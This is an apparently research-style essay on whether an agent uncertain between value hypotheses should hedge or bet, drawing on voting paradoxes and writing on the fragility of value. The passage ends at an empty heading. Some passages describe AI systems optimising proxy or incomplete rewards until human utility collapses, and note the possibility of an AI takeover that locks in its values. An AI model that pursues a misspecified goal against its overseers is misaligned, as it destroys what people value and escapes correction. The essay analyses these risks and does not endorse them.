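A product of several factors can have increasing returns even if none of the factors does. With five factors, doubling one while the other four stay fixed doubles the value, which is linear. Suppose each factor grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. Spreading x units evenly over the five then produces a value proportional to x^2.5, so doubling the budget multiplies the value by almost six. But an observer who varied one factor at a time would find diminishing returns in all five, and might therefore conclude that hedging is safe. In general, if each of m factors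 grows as x^a, the product has increasing returns whenever ma is above 1.

A split loses more when the hypotheses disagree about more ingredients. If two hypotheses each require five ingredients and share three, the agent can fund those three fully and halve only the others. The outcome then scores 1/4 under each hypothesis, compared with an average of 1/2 from a coin toss. If they share four, only one ingredient of each hypothesis is halved, so the split and the coin toss tie.

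The geometric mean of the factors (the m-th root of their product) behaves very differently when the agent splits its budget. The table compares it with the other two functions for a hypothesis with five ingredients.

| Ingredients | Leontief | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at full level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All halved | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| One halved, the rest full | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
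| One missing, the rest full | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product and the geometric mean rank sure outcomes in the same order, because taking a root never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. Asking people which of two certain futures they prefer would therefore never reveal which function describes their values, but asking them about gambles could. Suppose they must choose between half of every ingredient for certain and a 10% chance of the full amounts, with nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.10 under either function. The sure thing is worth only 0.03 under the product, which makes the gamble better, but it is worth 0.50 under the geometric mean, which makes the sure thing much better.

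Taking a further square root gives a third function with the same ranking, under which half of everything scores 0.71. If two hypotheses are equally likely and have no ingredients in common, splitting resources evenly between them is better under this function than betting everything on one. The two options tie under the geometric mean, and under the product the even split loses almost everything. Whether hedging fails therefore depends on attitudes to gambles as well as on complementarity, so a moral theory that only ranks outcomes can't settle whether hedging fails.

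### Choosing a compromise feature by feature

Some compromises consist of yes-or-no decisions instead of amounts. An agent might decide separately whether to include each feature of a plan, choosing whichever answer is more likely to be right. Suppose there are three possible features and three equally likely hypotheses, whose ideal packages are YYN, YNY and NYY, where Y means a feature is included and N means it is left out. Each feature appears in two of the three ideal packages, so the agent chooses YYY, which is ideal under none of the hypotheses.

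| Package | Features matched under the three hypotheses | Expected value if matches add up | Expected value if only the full package counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| YYN | 3, 1, 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| NNN | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the values of matching features add up, YYY is the best choice. It scores 2/3 under every hypothesis, while the best of the three ideal packages averages 5/9. If only the full package counts, YYY scores zero under every hypothesis, and each ideal package has a one in three chance of being right. An agent that wrongly assumes matches add up will therefore choose YYY and get nothing. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will choose an ideal package and get, on average, a sixth less than YYY would have given it.

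YYY can still win when complementarity is moderate. It wins by 0.44 to 0.41 if the score is the square of the fraction matched, but loses by 0.30 to 0.36 if the score is the cube.

The key question is whether values are separable, meaning the worth of one part doesn't depend on the others. Scores that add up across features are separable. Writers on voting use a weaker definition that requires only that a person's preferred answer on one issue stay the same whatever happens on the others. Full-package scoring fails even this test, because getting one feature right makes no difference unless the other two are also right.

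### The paradox of multiple elections

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed in *The paradox of multiple elections* that when people vote separately on several propositions in a referendum, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. The result carries over to value hypotheses if each ballot represents a hypothesis's ideal package and the share of voters who cast that ballot represents the agent's credence in the hypothesis.

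An earlier draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker includes an example with 11 voters and four offices, each contested by a Democrat (D) and a Republican (R). Two voters choose each of DDDR, DDRD, DRDD and RDDD, and three choose RRRR. The Democrat wins every office by 6 votes to 5, though nobody voted for DDDD and RRRR, its opposite, was the most popular combination. If the vote shares were credences in value hypotheses, and each matching office added a quarter of the full value, DDDD would have an expected value of 0.55 and RRRR 0.45. If only a complete match had value, DDDD would have an expected value of 0 and RRRR 0.27.

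The draft also proves a theorem that explains the appeal of deciding issue by issue. Suppose a combination gains one point for every office on which it agrees with a ballot and loses one for every office on which it differs. The combination with the highest total across all ballots is always the one that wins office by office, because the more popular answer on each office adds the most points. With three offices, a combination scores 3 points from a ballot that matches it exactly and 1 point from a ballot that differs on one office. Three ballots that each differ on one office therefore count as much as one exact match, which is reasonable only if partial agreement is worth that much.

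High enough confidence in each feature guarantees some credence that the complete package is ideal. That credence is at least 1 minus the sum of the agent's doubts about the individual features. If an agent is 95% confident about each of ten features, its credence in the package is at least 50%, but at 90% confidence it can be zero. With three features, it can be zero if the agent's confidence in each is two-thirds or less, and the agent's confidence in each part of YYY is two-thirds.

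Counting near misses does not always help either. Scarsini (1998) proved in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that the winning combination and all those sufficiently close to it can receive no votes. Suppose there are 101 features in a circle and 101 equally likely hypotheses, each of which favours a different run of 51 neighbouring features and opposes the other 50. Every feature has a majority of 51 to 50, so the agent chooses all 101 features and gets 50 wrong under every hypothesis.

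If value adds up across matched features, this compromise scores 0.505 and a bet on one hypothesis averages 0.500, so compromising gains almost nothing over betting. If a package is worthless unless it matches at least 60% of the features, the compromise is worthless under every hypothesis, but a bet on one hypothesis meets that threshold under 41 of the 101 hypotheses, because the hypotheses' runs overlap.

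The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified a related problem that can arise even when voters' satisfaction depends only on how many decisions match their wishes. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes it as a case in which most voters would be happier if every decision went the other way. Suppose five voters are deciding on three proposals. Three of them want YNN, NYN and NNY respectively, and the other two want YYY. Each proposal passes by three votes to two, but the first three voters each lose on two proposals and would prefer NNN.

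*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites two conditions that each rule out Anscombe's paradox. Either the majorities on the separate issues average at least three-quarters, or any two voters disagree on less than about 41% of the issues. For an agent maximising expected value, the paradox is less serious than the loss of a whole package. If the five voters are equally likely hypotheses, YYY still has an expected score of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for NNN. YYY is therefore the better choice, although the agent will probably achieve only a third of what matters.

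### Evidence from real ballots

Brams and colleagues looked for the paradox in the ballots that about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters cast on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. The county's voters approved 11 and rejected 17, but none of them had voted for that exact combination. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as the draft acknowledges, there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so nearly all of them were bound to receive no votes.

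A better test comes from three related propositions on the same ballot, which Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examined in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* The propositions were to buy and protect forests, fund water projects and improve parks. The forest and park propositions got more yes votes than no votes, while the water proposition narrowly lost.

| Forests, water, parks | Ballots |
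|---|---|
| YYY | 430,807 |
| NNN | 422,916 |
| YNN | 129,729 |
| NYY | 128,153 |
| YNY (winner) | 99,176 |
| NYN | 64,102 |
| NNY | 54,629 |
| YYN | 49,604 |

The winning combination, YNY, came fifth out of eight. Excluding abstentions, it was the first choice of 7% of these voters, compared with 31% for YYY. YNY matched 51.4% of the answers to individual propositions on these ballots, and YYY matched 50.6%. The issue-by-issue result therefore increased agreement by less than one percentage point but completely satisfied far fewer people.

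The ballots record only first choices, so they don't show that YNY was worthless to everyone else. Brams and colleagues suspect that nearly all the YYY and NNN voters preferred a mixed result to the opposite of what they had chosen. If so, the compromise had some value for most of them, though Brams and colleagues still call it dubious.

Other cases are mixed. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though Brams and colleagues calculate that only 18% of members voted for both. This was the third most popular of the four possible combinations, the lowest a winning combination can rank with two issues and no abstentions. In the 1976 federal elections, by contrast, Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress, which was also the most common combination in the congressional districts the draft examined.

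### When one decision depends on another

The paradox concerns how many voters chose a combination. Whether the winning combination is bad for them depends on their other preferences, and it can be very bad when those preferences are non-separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue depends on the outcome of another. Brams and colleagues give the example of a voter who wants longer prison sentences and new prisons to house the extra inmates. The voter's second choice is neither, and the worst result is longer sentences without new prisons.

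Suppose an agent has a credence of 49% that the best policy is to lengthen sentences and build new prisons, 48% that it is to do neither, and 3% that it is to lengthen sentences without building prisons. The agent then has a total credence of 52% in longer sentences but only 49% in new prisons. If it decides the two questions separately, it will lengthen sentences without building prisons. If that is the worst result under both leading hypotheses, the agent is 97% confident that it has chosen the worst available option.

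Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when voters have non-separable preferences, the winner can be a Condorcet loser, a combination that would lose a head-to-head vote against every alternative. It can even be a combination that every voter ranks last. They also report a real instance of such a paradox in a vote on the Internet.

Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, illustrate the problem with the example of a town deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two voters want only the pool, two want only the court, and all four think building both is the worst outcome. A fifth voter wants both. If everyone votes for their favourite combination, each project passes by three votes to two, and the town builds both.

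Separate votes on three proposals can produce the outcome that every voter ranks last. In *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter, three roommates vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. Each wants a different two of the three (the YYN, YNY and NYY of the earlier example), and each believes they can't afford all three. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, so the roommates get all three, the combination they all rank last.

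The roommates' preferences are non-separable because the purchases draw on the same money. In *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (2011), Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats modelled voters who care about total cost and found that these voters' preferences are non-separable in all but extreme cases. A shared budget can thus make the worth of one project depend on the others, even when the projects are otherwise unrelated.

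Researchers disagree about how common non-separable preferences are. There are 24 ways to rank the four possible results of two yes-or-no votes, and Brams and colleagues count eight in which the preferred answer on each issue never depends on the other. For three issues, the figure is 384 out of 40,320, or less than 1%. Lang and Xia cite the rarity of separable rankings as one reason to doubt that voters have them. But these are counts of possible rankings, and real voters' preferences aren't distributed randomly among them. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) cites earlier research suggesting that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and aid to families with children.

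### Why separability isn't always enough

Separable preferences prevent some of these failures. According to a theorem in *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, if all voters have separable preferences and one combination would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, then voting issue by issue selects that combination. But there may be no such combination, and then a compromise can be worse for everyone than some alternative.

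In *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) imagine three voters who elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief. Each voter supports two of the three winners. But the first voter cares mostly about the sheriff, the second about the judge and the third about the fire chief, and each loses that contest, so all three would have preferred the three losing candidates.

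The same thing can happen with the packages YYN, YNY and NYY. Suppose each hypothesis gives a weight of 0.6 to the feature it opposes and 0.2 to each of the two it favours. The majority choice, YYY, then scores 0.4 under every hypothesis, while NNN scores 0.6. Choosing any one hypothesis's preferred package averages only 0.47, so the best choice is still a compromise, but it is NNN rather than YYY. An agent can find it feature by feature if it multiplies each credence by the weight that hypothesis gives the feature. Before dividing by three for the equal credences, each feature has a total of 0.4 in favour and 0.6 against.

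Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, proved that a rule without access to such weights can't reliably avoid this failure. Among rules that treat voters equally and apply the same procedure to each proposal, only majority voting can guarantee a result on the voters' Pareto boundary, and only when there are two proposals and an odd number of voters.

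The proof has two cases. If the winning combination is some voter's first choice, any change makes that voter worse off, so the result is Pareto optimal. If it is no one's first choice, every voter has lost on at least one proposal. Each of them might care more about that proposal than about all the others combined, in which case they would all prefer to reverse every decision. The rule uses only yes-or-no answers, which don't show whether voters have such preferences.

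Benoît and Kornhauser extended the result to rules that treat voters unequally. With at least three seats to fill, the only seat-by-seat rule that never selects an assembly every voter likes less than some other assembly is a dictatorship, which follows one voter on every seat. An uncertain agent would do the equivalent by following the same hypothesis on every feature. An agent that knows how much each feature matters doesn't have to do this, because it can use that information to find a better compromise, as it did with NNN.

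### Deciding in sequence or choosing whole packages

One remedy is to vote on the issues in turn, so that voters can take earlier results into account. Once the town has approved the pool, the two voters who wanted only the court will vote against adding the court. Lacy and Niou found that sequential voting keeps Condorcet losers and combinations that everyone ranks last from winning.

Voting on proposals one at a time doesn't prevent all bad compromises. Lang and Xia describe an electorate in which just under half the voters favour YYN (yes to the first two proposals, no to the third), an equal number favour YNY, and one voter favours NYY. Everyone's second choice is NNN. At each step, voters support the answer that leads to their favourite among the combinations still available. Both large groups vote for the first proposal, so it passes. The single voter then gives the YYN group a majority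 for the second proposal and the YNY group a majority for the third. The result is YYY, though every voter would have preferred NNN.

The first two decisions were mistakes only because of what came later. Lang and Xia argue that sequential voting works much better if the issues can be put in an order where nobody's preference on one issue depends on later ones. For example, a town could decide whether to build a pool before deciding how to heat it. Even then, they find that the result isn't always efficient. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) showed that finding a better order also isn't a complete solution when voters act strategically.

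The alternative is to choose between whole packages. When there are only two or three related propositions, Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many combinations as they like, or rank them. They think ranking more than eight combinations is probably too much to ask of a voter.

A computer that knew how every hypothesis scores every package could calculate the expected value of all 268 million combinations of 28 features, and it would never choose YYY when only full packages count. With 100 features, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. The task is manageable if the features fall into groups whose values add up, since ten groups of ten features require only 10,240 calculations. But a mistake about which features belong together could make the computer choose the worthless compromise again.

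## Which accounts of what is good have these shapes?

How dangerous hedging is in practice depends on which of these shapes real values have. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values reliably and in detail. Even if values are that fragile, a compromise between rival versions of them may not be hopeless, because Yudkowsky's argument concerns values that leave something out, and an agent that hedges may leave out nothing.

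### Yudkowsky's three omissions

Yudkowsky imagines minds that each have all human values but one. A mind without boredom finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that values everything except subjective experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose omission would destroy all value on its own, but that not every omission would.

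The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has a starker comparison on its page about the complexity of value. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90% like the friend.

Yudkowsky's cases don't imply that hedging fails. The Leontief function, the product and the geometric mean all fit his examples, but halving every ingredient destroys almost all the value only under the product. Someone could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about boredom and still think that halving every ingredient only halves the value.

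If values work like phone numbers, hedging fails. Dialing five digits from one friend's number and five from another's reaches neither friend, so a caller unsure which number is right should dial one of them in full. Yudkowsky's remark that some omissions are survivable suggests that human values are less sensitive to error than phone numbers are.

Hedging can even partly make up for something valuable that one hypothesis omits. Suppose an AI divides its resources between the quality of experiences and their novelty. Under the true hypothesis, value is the geometric mean of the two, scaled so that an even division scores 1. Under a rival hypothesis that omits boredom, only quality counts. An AI that is certain of the rival spends nothing on novelty, so its outcome scores zero under the true hypothesis. If it has 10% credence in the true hypothesis, it spends about 1.2% of its resources on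 novelty, and that score rises to 0.22.

This repair depends on the first units of novelty being very valuable. If quality and novelty are perfect complements, as friendship and fun were in the earlier example, the AI spends nothing on novelty unless its credence in the true hypothesis is above one-third.

Hedging between two incomplete hypotheses can also fail. Suppose an AI can't decide whether feelings or real accomplishments matter, so it fills half the universe with people in experience machines and the other half with unconscious inventors. Both things Yudkowsky wants exist somewhere, but nobody enjoys a real discovery. The AI needed a third hypothesis, under which the feeling and the accomplishment have to occur together.

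Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise the claim about omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources, but gives an AI a reward that includes only some of them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which endless optimisation of this reward makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The person can do better by using a reward that refers to the full state of the world, or by updating the reward over time. An AI that hedges gets some of the benefit of a fuller reward if any of its hypotheses includes the missing attributes.

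However, a proxy can include every attribute of value and still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a suggestion that researchers also study proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than human values. For example, a proxy might add up five ingredients when true value is their product. An AI that maximises the sum will put all its resources into whichever ingredient is easiest to increase, leaving the others at zero and producing no value.

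### How fragile is value?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, questioned the thesis in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* In the usual examples, someone lists human values and forgets one, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system's imperfect model of a face usually still looks like a face, and she expects errors in learned values to be similarly mild.

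Grace also thinks the argument assumes that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If people can continue to correct AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. Even if some errors became permanent, she thinks the result might still be a utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

The later *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'* objects that the debate lacks a well-defined question. Fragility measures sensitivity, so it depends on which changes to an agent's values one considers and on how the agent acts. A flawed description of human values might be disastrous if an AI maximises it but tolerable if the AI optimises it only mildly.

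According to the review, an agent that has no idea which goal is right and must commit to a plan immediately can't guarantee, even by hedging, that it will lose less than half of what it could have achieved under the true goal. If value is linear, an even split between two goals loses exactly half, and with increasing returns it loses more.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that it is clearer to ask under which measure of distance values are fragile. Two descriptions that seem similar to a person may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, and vice versa. He sketched a toy model in which value falls with the square of the distance from the best possible world, steeply in directions that people care about and gently in others. Wentworth warned that the model has many problems, but it helps distinguish fragility from the failure of hedging.

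Suppose two equally likely hypotheses have different ideal worlds, and each ideal scores 1 under its own hypothesis and 0 under the other. Value is then fragile, since a maximiser with the wrong hypothesis achieves nothing of value. But if the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, the world halfway between the two ideals loses only a quarter of the value. It scores 0.75 under both hypotheses, while betting on one ideal scores 0.50 on average.

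Value can't keep falling ever faster with distance from the ideal if the worst outcome is merely worthless. If value instead follows a bell curve around each hypothesis's ideal, the halfway world scores higher than a bet on one ideal unless the ideals are much further apart than the curves are wide. When the ideals are two standard deviations apart, the halfway world scores 0.61 under both hypotheses, and a bet averages 0.57. When they are four standard deviations apart, the halfway world scores 0.14 and a bet averages 0.50.

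*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research plan, gives examples of both mild and extreme sensitivity. If values behave like a smooth convex loss function, a small change in the parameters moves the optimum only slightly. Putting a minus sign in front of the whole description is also a small change, but it makes the AI seek the worst possible outcome. The plan predicts that a significant fraction of realistic errors would lead to catastrophe and another significant fraction to a good outcome. Hedging between a description and its negative doesn't help, because at equal credences the two values of each option cancel, leaving every option with an expected value of zero.

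In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument for fragility. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law in which a slightly wrong utility function loses its correlation with the true one once a powerful optimiser searches far beyond familiar options. The option that scores highest on the wrong function should then be no better, by the true one, than an option picked at random. Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

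He also observes that the argument would apply to people as well as AIs. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life in an experience machine. Even utilitarians who want to maximize pleasure might settle on slightly different conceptions of it, and each would then regard the others' ideal universe as nearly worthless.

Hedging can work well even when extremal Goodhart applies. Suppose an optimiser searches a million options, and each option's scores under two hypotheses are independent draws from a standard bell curve, where a typical option scores zero. The best option under one hypothesis scores about 4.9 under it and, on average, zero under the other. But with so many options, some score well under both, and the one with the highest combined score gets about 3.4 under each, or 71% of the maximum.

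This no longer works if the scores have a fat tail, with a few options vastly better than the rest. Suppose the probability that an option scores above s is 1/s². The best of a million options scores about 1,000, but an optimiser can expect to find only one that scores above 32 under both hypotheses, so the best single compromise achieves about 3% of the maximum. To satisfy both hypotheses, an agent therefore has to make two different things and divide its resources between them, as with Demski's paperclips and staples. How much it loses depends on the returns to resources, which an argument about extreme optimisation does not settle.

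### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give a more explicit account in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a future could be free, rich and happy and still miss most of the value that humanity could have achieved. For example, it might have the wrong population size, mistreat digital minds, or fill the galaxies with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, when these matter too. They suggest that value may come from many such factors multiplied together, so that one serious mistake removes most of it.

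Their toy model draws each factor independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product of N factors is 2^(−N). With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th scores 0.48.

The essay defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64 in this model, and a "mostly great" future as one with at least half that value. About 0.6% of the futures in the model are mostly great.

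Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with analogies. One is that wealth has a roughly lognormal distribution, as it would if it were the product of several causes. This analogy is about how people come to have money, so it is evidence about production more than about value. Another is that someone with good health, money and relationships may still be much worse off than they could be because of chronic pain or depression. This shows that one factor can matter a great deal, but that would also be true if value were the minimum or the geometric mean of the factors.

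The choice between these functions affects the conclusion. The essay gives six factors with the values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, their geometric mean is 0.53 and their product is 0.021. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, so a score of 0.021 means that getting this future for certain is only as good as a 2.1% chance of the ideal future and a 97.9% chance of extinction. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, they acknowledge that most people would intuitively prefer a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" to a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They think this intuition is mistaken, but it is some evidence against the product.

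Even if value is a product of several factors, whether hedging fails depends on how the agent's doubts about those factors are related. Suppose each of five issues, such as how to treat digital minds, has two possible answers. The right answer scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and a compromise scores 0.7 whichever answer is right. Compromising on all five yields 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

If the five doubts are independent and each answer has a credence of one half, an agent that bets on every issue has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so its expected score is 0.03. Compromising is much better. But if the answers come as two rival packages, one of which is right about everything, betting on one package has an expected score of 0.50. Under the product, compromise between complete moral theories therefore loses far more than compromise on separate questions.

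Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the summary, pointed out a problem with using the model to set priorities. If value depends on many factors, an intervention that fixes one of them leaves most of the others wrong. It might raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. Shulman thinks worlds where value isn't so fragile matter far more, because success there achieves the optimum itself.

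His point also applies to an agent that doesn't know how fragile value is. If a hundred flaws each remove 10% of the remaining value, only about 0.003% of the original is left. Doubling that amount gains less than a 1% improvement would in a world where value is robust. So unless the agent is very confident that value is fragile, it should mostly plan for the case where it isn't.

MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are 100 factors but perhaps not if there are five, and that some interventions might improve all the factors together. He also said a world might be robust for two reasons. Future people might converge on the right values, in which case he accepts Shulman's argument. Or the correct ethical theory might be easy to satisfy, in which case the comparison depends on normalisation. He thinks it would be a big mistake to assume that the gap between extinction and the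 optimum matters equally under every theory.

Another criticism is that the factors can't be negative, so the model has no futures worse than extinction. Moorhouse accepted in a *Better Futures* discussion thread that the essays leave out such futures to keep the argument focused, though he doesn't consider them unimportant or very unlikely. He added that a tiny fraction of the best feasible value can still be wildly better than the world today. A hedging compromise that scores 0.03 is therefore terrible only compared with what was possible.

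### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as nearly the best, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. To classify a view, they imagine the futures that might occur if humanity survives but nobody tries harder than today to bring about the best outcome. The view is fussy if futures it counts as nearly the best are very unlikely among these, with a probability below, say, 1%.

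Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia has a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, living mainly on an unspoilt Earth. If value is linear in resources, this utopia achieves very little of the value that is feasible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. On a linear view, a civilisation must also use its resources in the right way to come close to the best feasible value. They think value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, so that the best uses achieve far more than almost any others.

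A bounded view limits how much value is possible. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity affects such a small part that the view is linear in practice, just as a small donor faces nearly linear returns. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough for humanity to get close to it, the view may be easygoing. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that many such views become fussy because they are so sensitive to small amounts of bad, and that the rest have serious problems.

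Hedging can work even when a view is fussy. A linear view is extremely fussy, yet an agent that devotes half the galaxies to it and uses them well achieves half the value. Suppose one hypothesis values only pleasure and another values friendship and knowledge, and both are linear. An agent that devotes half its resources to each ideal gets at least half the value under both. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that there is often no safe option that is great on most moral views, but an outcome can fall well short of great without being worthless.

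Superlinear views, which have increasing returns to resources, would make hedging fail. Moorhouse and MacAskill set these views aside as very implausible. They object that the views aren't separable, and call them "ultra-fanatical" because the views imply that it would be right to accept a high probability of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

The charge of fanaticism is convincing only for steep curves. Suppose faster settlement would secure 1% more resources. If value is linear in resources, it would be worth accepting an extinction risk of up to about 1% to get them. If value is the square of resources, the limit is about 2%. If value is resources raised to the hundredth power, the limit is an extreme 63%. But squared value already makes an even split worth half as much as a coin toss for all the resources.

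The separability objection applies to both mild and steep curves. It is also the better reason to think that hedging rarely fails at a cosmic scale, since what happens in one galaxy seems unlikely to become more valuable because a billion others are similar. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that practical returns can increase over some range even when value is linear. Their argument concerns the quantity of resources, so a compromise on the quality of a civilisation could still fail if value is a product of several factors.

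### The value of variety

MacAskill has since developed a view that is both fussy and favourable to hedging. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, he observes that most theories of population ethics imply that a monoculture is best. If one kind of life produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources, the ideal future would consist almost entirely of copies of it. MacAskill thinks a varied world is better, even if its inhabitants are slightly less happy on average.

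On his view, experiences belong to types, and similar types lie close together in a landscape. The more wellbeing one part of the landscape already contains, the less value additional wellbeing adds there, and the total value from that part has an upper limit. The value of a world is the sum of the value across the whole landscape. He compares this to lighting a colour wheel with many small lamps, where each region can become only so bright.

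Suppose the landscape has 100 regions that can each contribute 1% of the possible value, and a region with r units of resources achieves a fraction 1 − e^(−r) of its share. If a civilisation spends 300 units creating only human-like lives, which occupy ten of the regions, it achieves about 10% of the possible value. If it gives half its resources to ten other regions, it achieves about 20%. If it spreads them evenly over all 100, it achieves 95%.

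In a reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that the view makes eutopia a very narrow target, much as Yudkowsky's example of boredom suggests. On this view, a future of joyful and diverse lives could still lack most of the possible value if it contained no alien or artificial forms of life. An agent that hedged between human and alien ideals would therefore do better than one that followed either. But MacAskill expects value to grow almost linearly with the number of experiences of one type until there are many similar ones, so an agent with few resources would gain little by spreading them across types.

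MacAskill considers the objection that variety only seems valuable because people are uncertain about what is good, and a diverse future is more likely to contain some of it. He agrees that people should sometimes hedge, but thinks hedging doesn't explain the whole intuition. He believes that most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time and never get bored, would still choose a range of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one.

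The objection also depends on an assumption about shape, because uncertainty can explain a preference for variety only if returns diminish or the agent dislikes risk.

### Balanced lives, organic wholes and capabilities

Thomas Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) examines the ideal of balancing different kinds of achievement within a single life. If a balanced life is better than a lopsided one with the same total achievement, then each additional achievement of one kind adds less value. Hedging between hypotheses that favour different kinds then looks attractive.

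Even a small credence in this ideal can settle a close decision. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.45 that only knowledge matters, 0.45 that only friendship does, and 0.10 that a life's value is the sum of the square roots of the two, scaled so that an even division scores 1. The first two hypotheses are linear, so without the third, devoting a life to knowledge would tie with dividing it evenly. With the third included, devoting a life to knowledge has an expected value of 0.52, and dividing it evenly has an expected value of 0.55.

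The standard charge against well-rounded people is that they are dilettantes who try many things and do none of them well. Hurka answers by separating the value of achievements from the effort they require. Balance may be good in itself even if, in practice, spreading one's effort produces too little achievement to be worthwhile.

As with the fighter's kicks in Rao's model, the result depends on both how time produces achievement and how achievement is valued. If achievement grows with the cube of time and value with the square root of achievement, a specialist scores 1 and someone who divides their time evenly between two pursuits scores 0.71. So someone who believes in balance can still have good reason to specialise.

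The philosopher Matthew Hammerton has asked whether balance matters to the meaning of a life as it does to well-being. A painter who neglects her health and friends may live badly but still have a deeply meaningful life. If meaning depends more on devotion than on balance, an agent that divides a life among several projects could promote well-being while losing much of the life's meaning.

G. E. Moore's idea of organic unities is closer to the complements Yudkowsky describes. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and mere consciousness each have little value, but that the conscious appreciation of beauty is among the greatest goods.

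Hurka distinguished two versions of this idea in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998). In one, the parts keep their own values and the combination adds further value. In the other, the parts change in value when they are combined. For each outcome, the two versions can give the same total value, so an agent deciding whether to hedge doesn't need to choose between them.

Under Moore's principle of organic unities, a compromise is bad if it separates the parts of a valuable whole. If a museum's paintings are in one country and its audience is in another, the parts all exist but produce none of the value. A smaller museum with a smaller audience may keep a proportional share of it. The principle doesn't imply that value rises faster or slower than the number of such wholes, so by itself it gives no reason to bet.

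Martha Nussbaum sets out thresholds most explicitly. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and play, and argues that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each. A surplus of one can't compensate for a shortage of another. Nussbaum offers this as a minimum standard of justice, so an agent must make further assumptions to score outcomes with it, and whether hedging succeeds can depend on those assumptions.

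Suppose a country has 100 citizens and a budget of 100 units, and it costs one unit to bring one citizen up to all ten thresholds. A rival hypothesis favours spending the money on something else, so the government gives each hypothesis half. The 50 units for the thresholds can bring 50 people up to all ten, but nobody gets there if the government spreads the money evenly over all the citizens. Bringing 50 people up achieves half the value if the score is the proportion of citizens above the thresholds, but none if the score is zero until everyone is above them. With a budget of 200 units, the government could meet the strictest version of the standard and still have half its money left for the rival hypothesis.

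## What do measured preferences and trade-offs show?

Nussbaum argued for her thresholds philosophically, but marketers, economists and ecologists have measured how people and wildlife respond to similar trade-offs. Their results suggest that must-have features are common and that many people treat different goods as complements. Splitting a budget between two complete packages would be a mistake if value had increasing returns, but neither finding establishes that it does. The studies of people measure what they want, so they are most relevant to value hypotheses under which people's wants matter.

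### Must-have features

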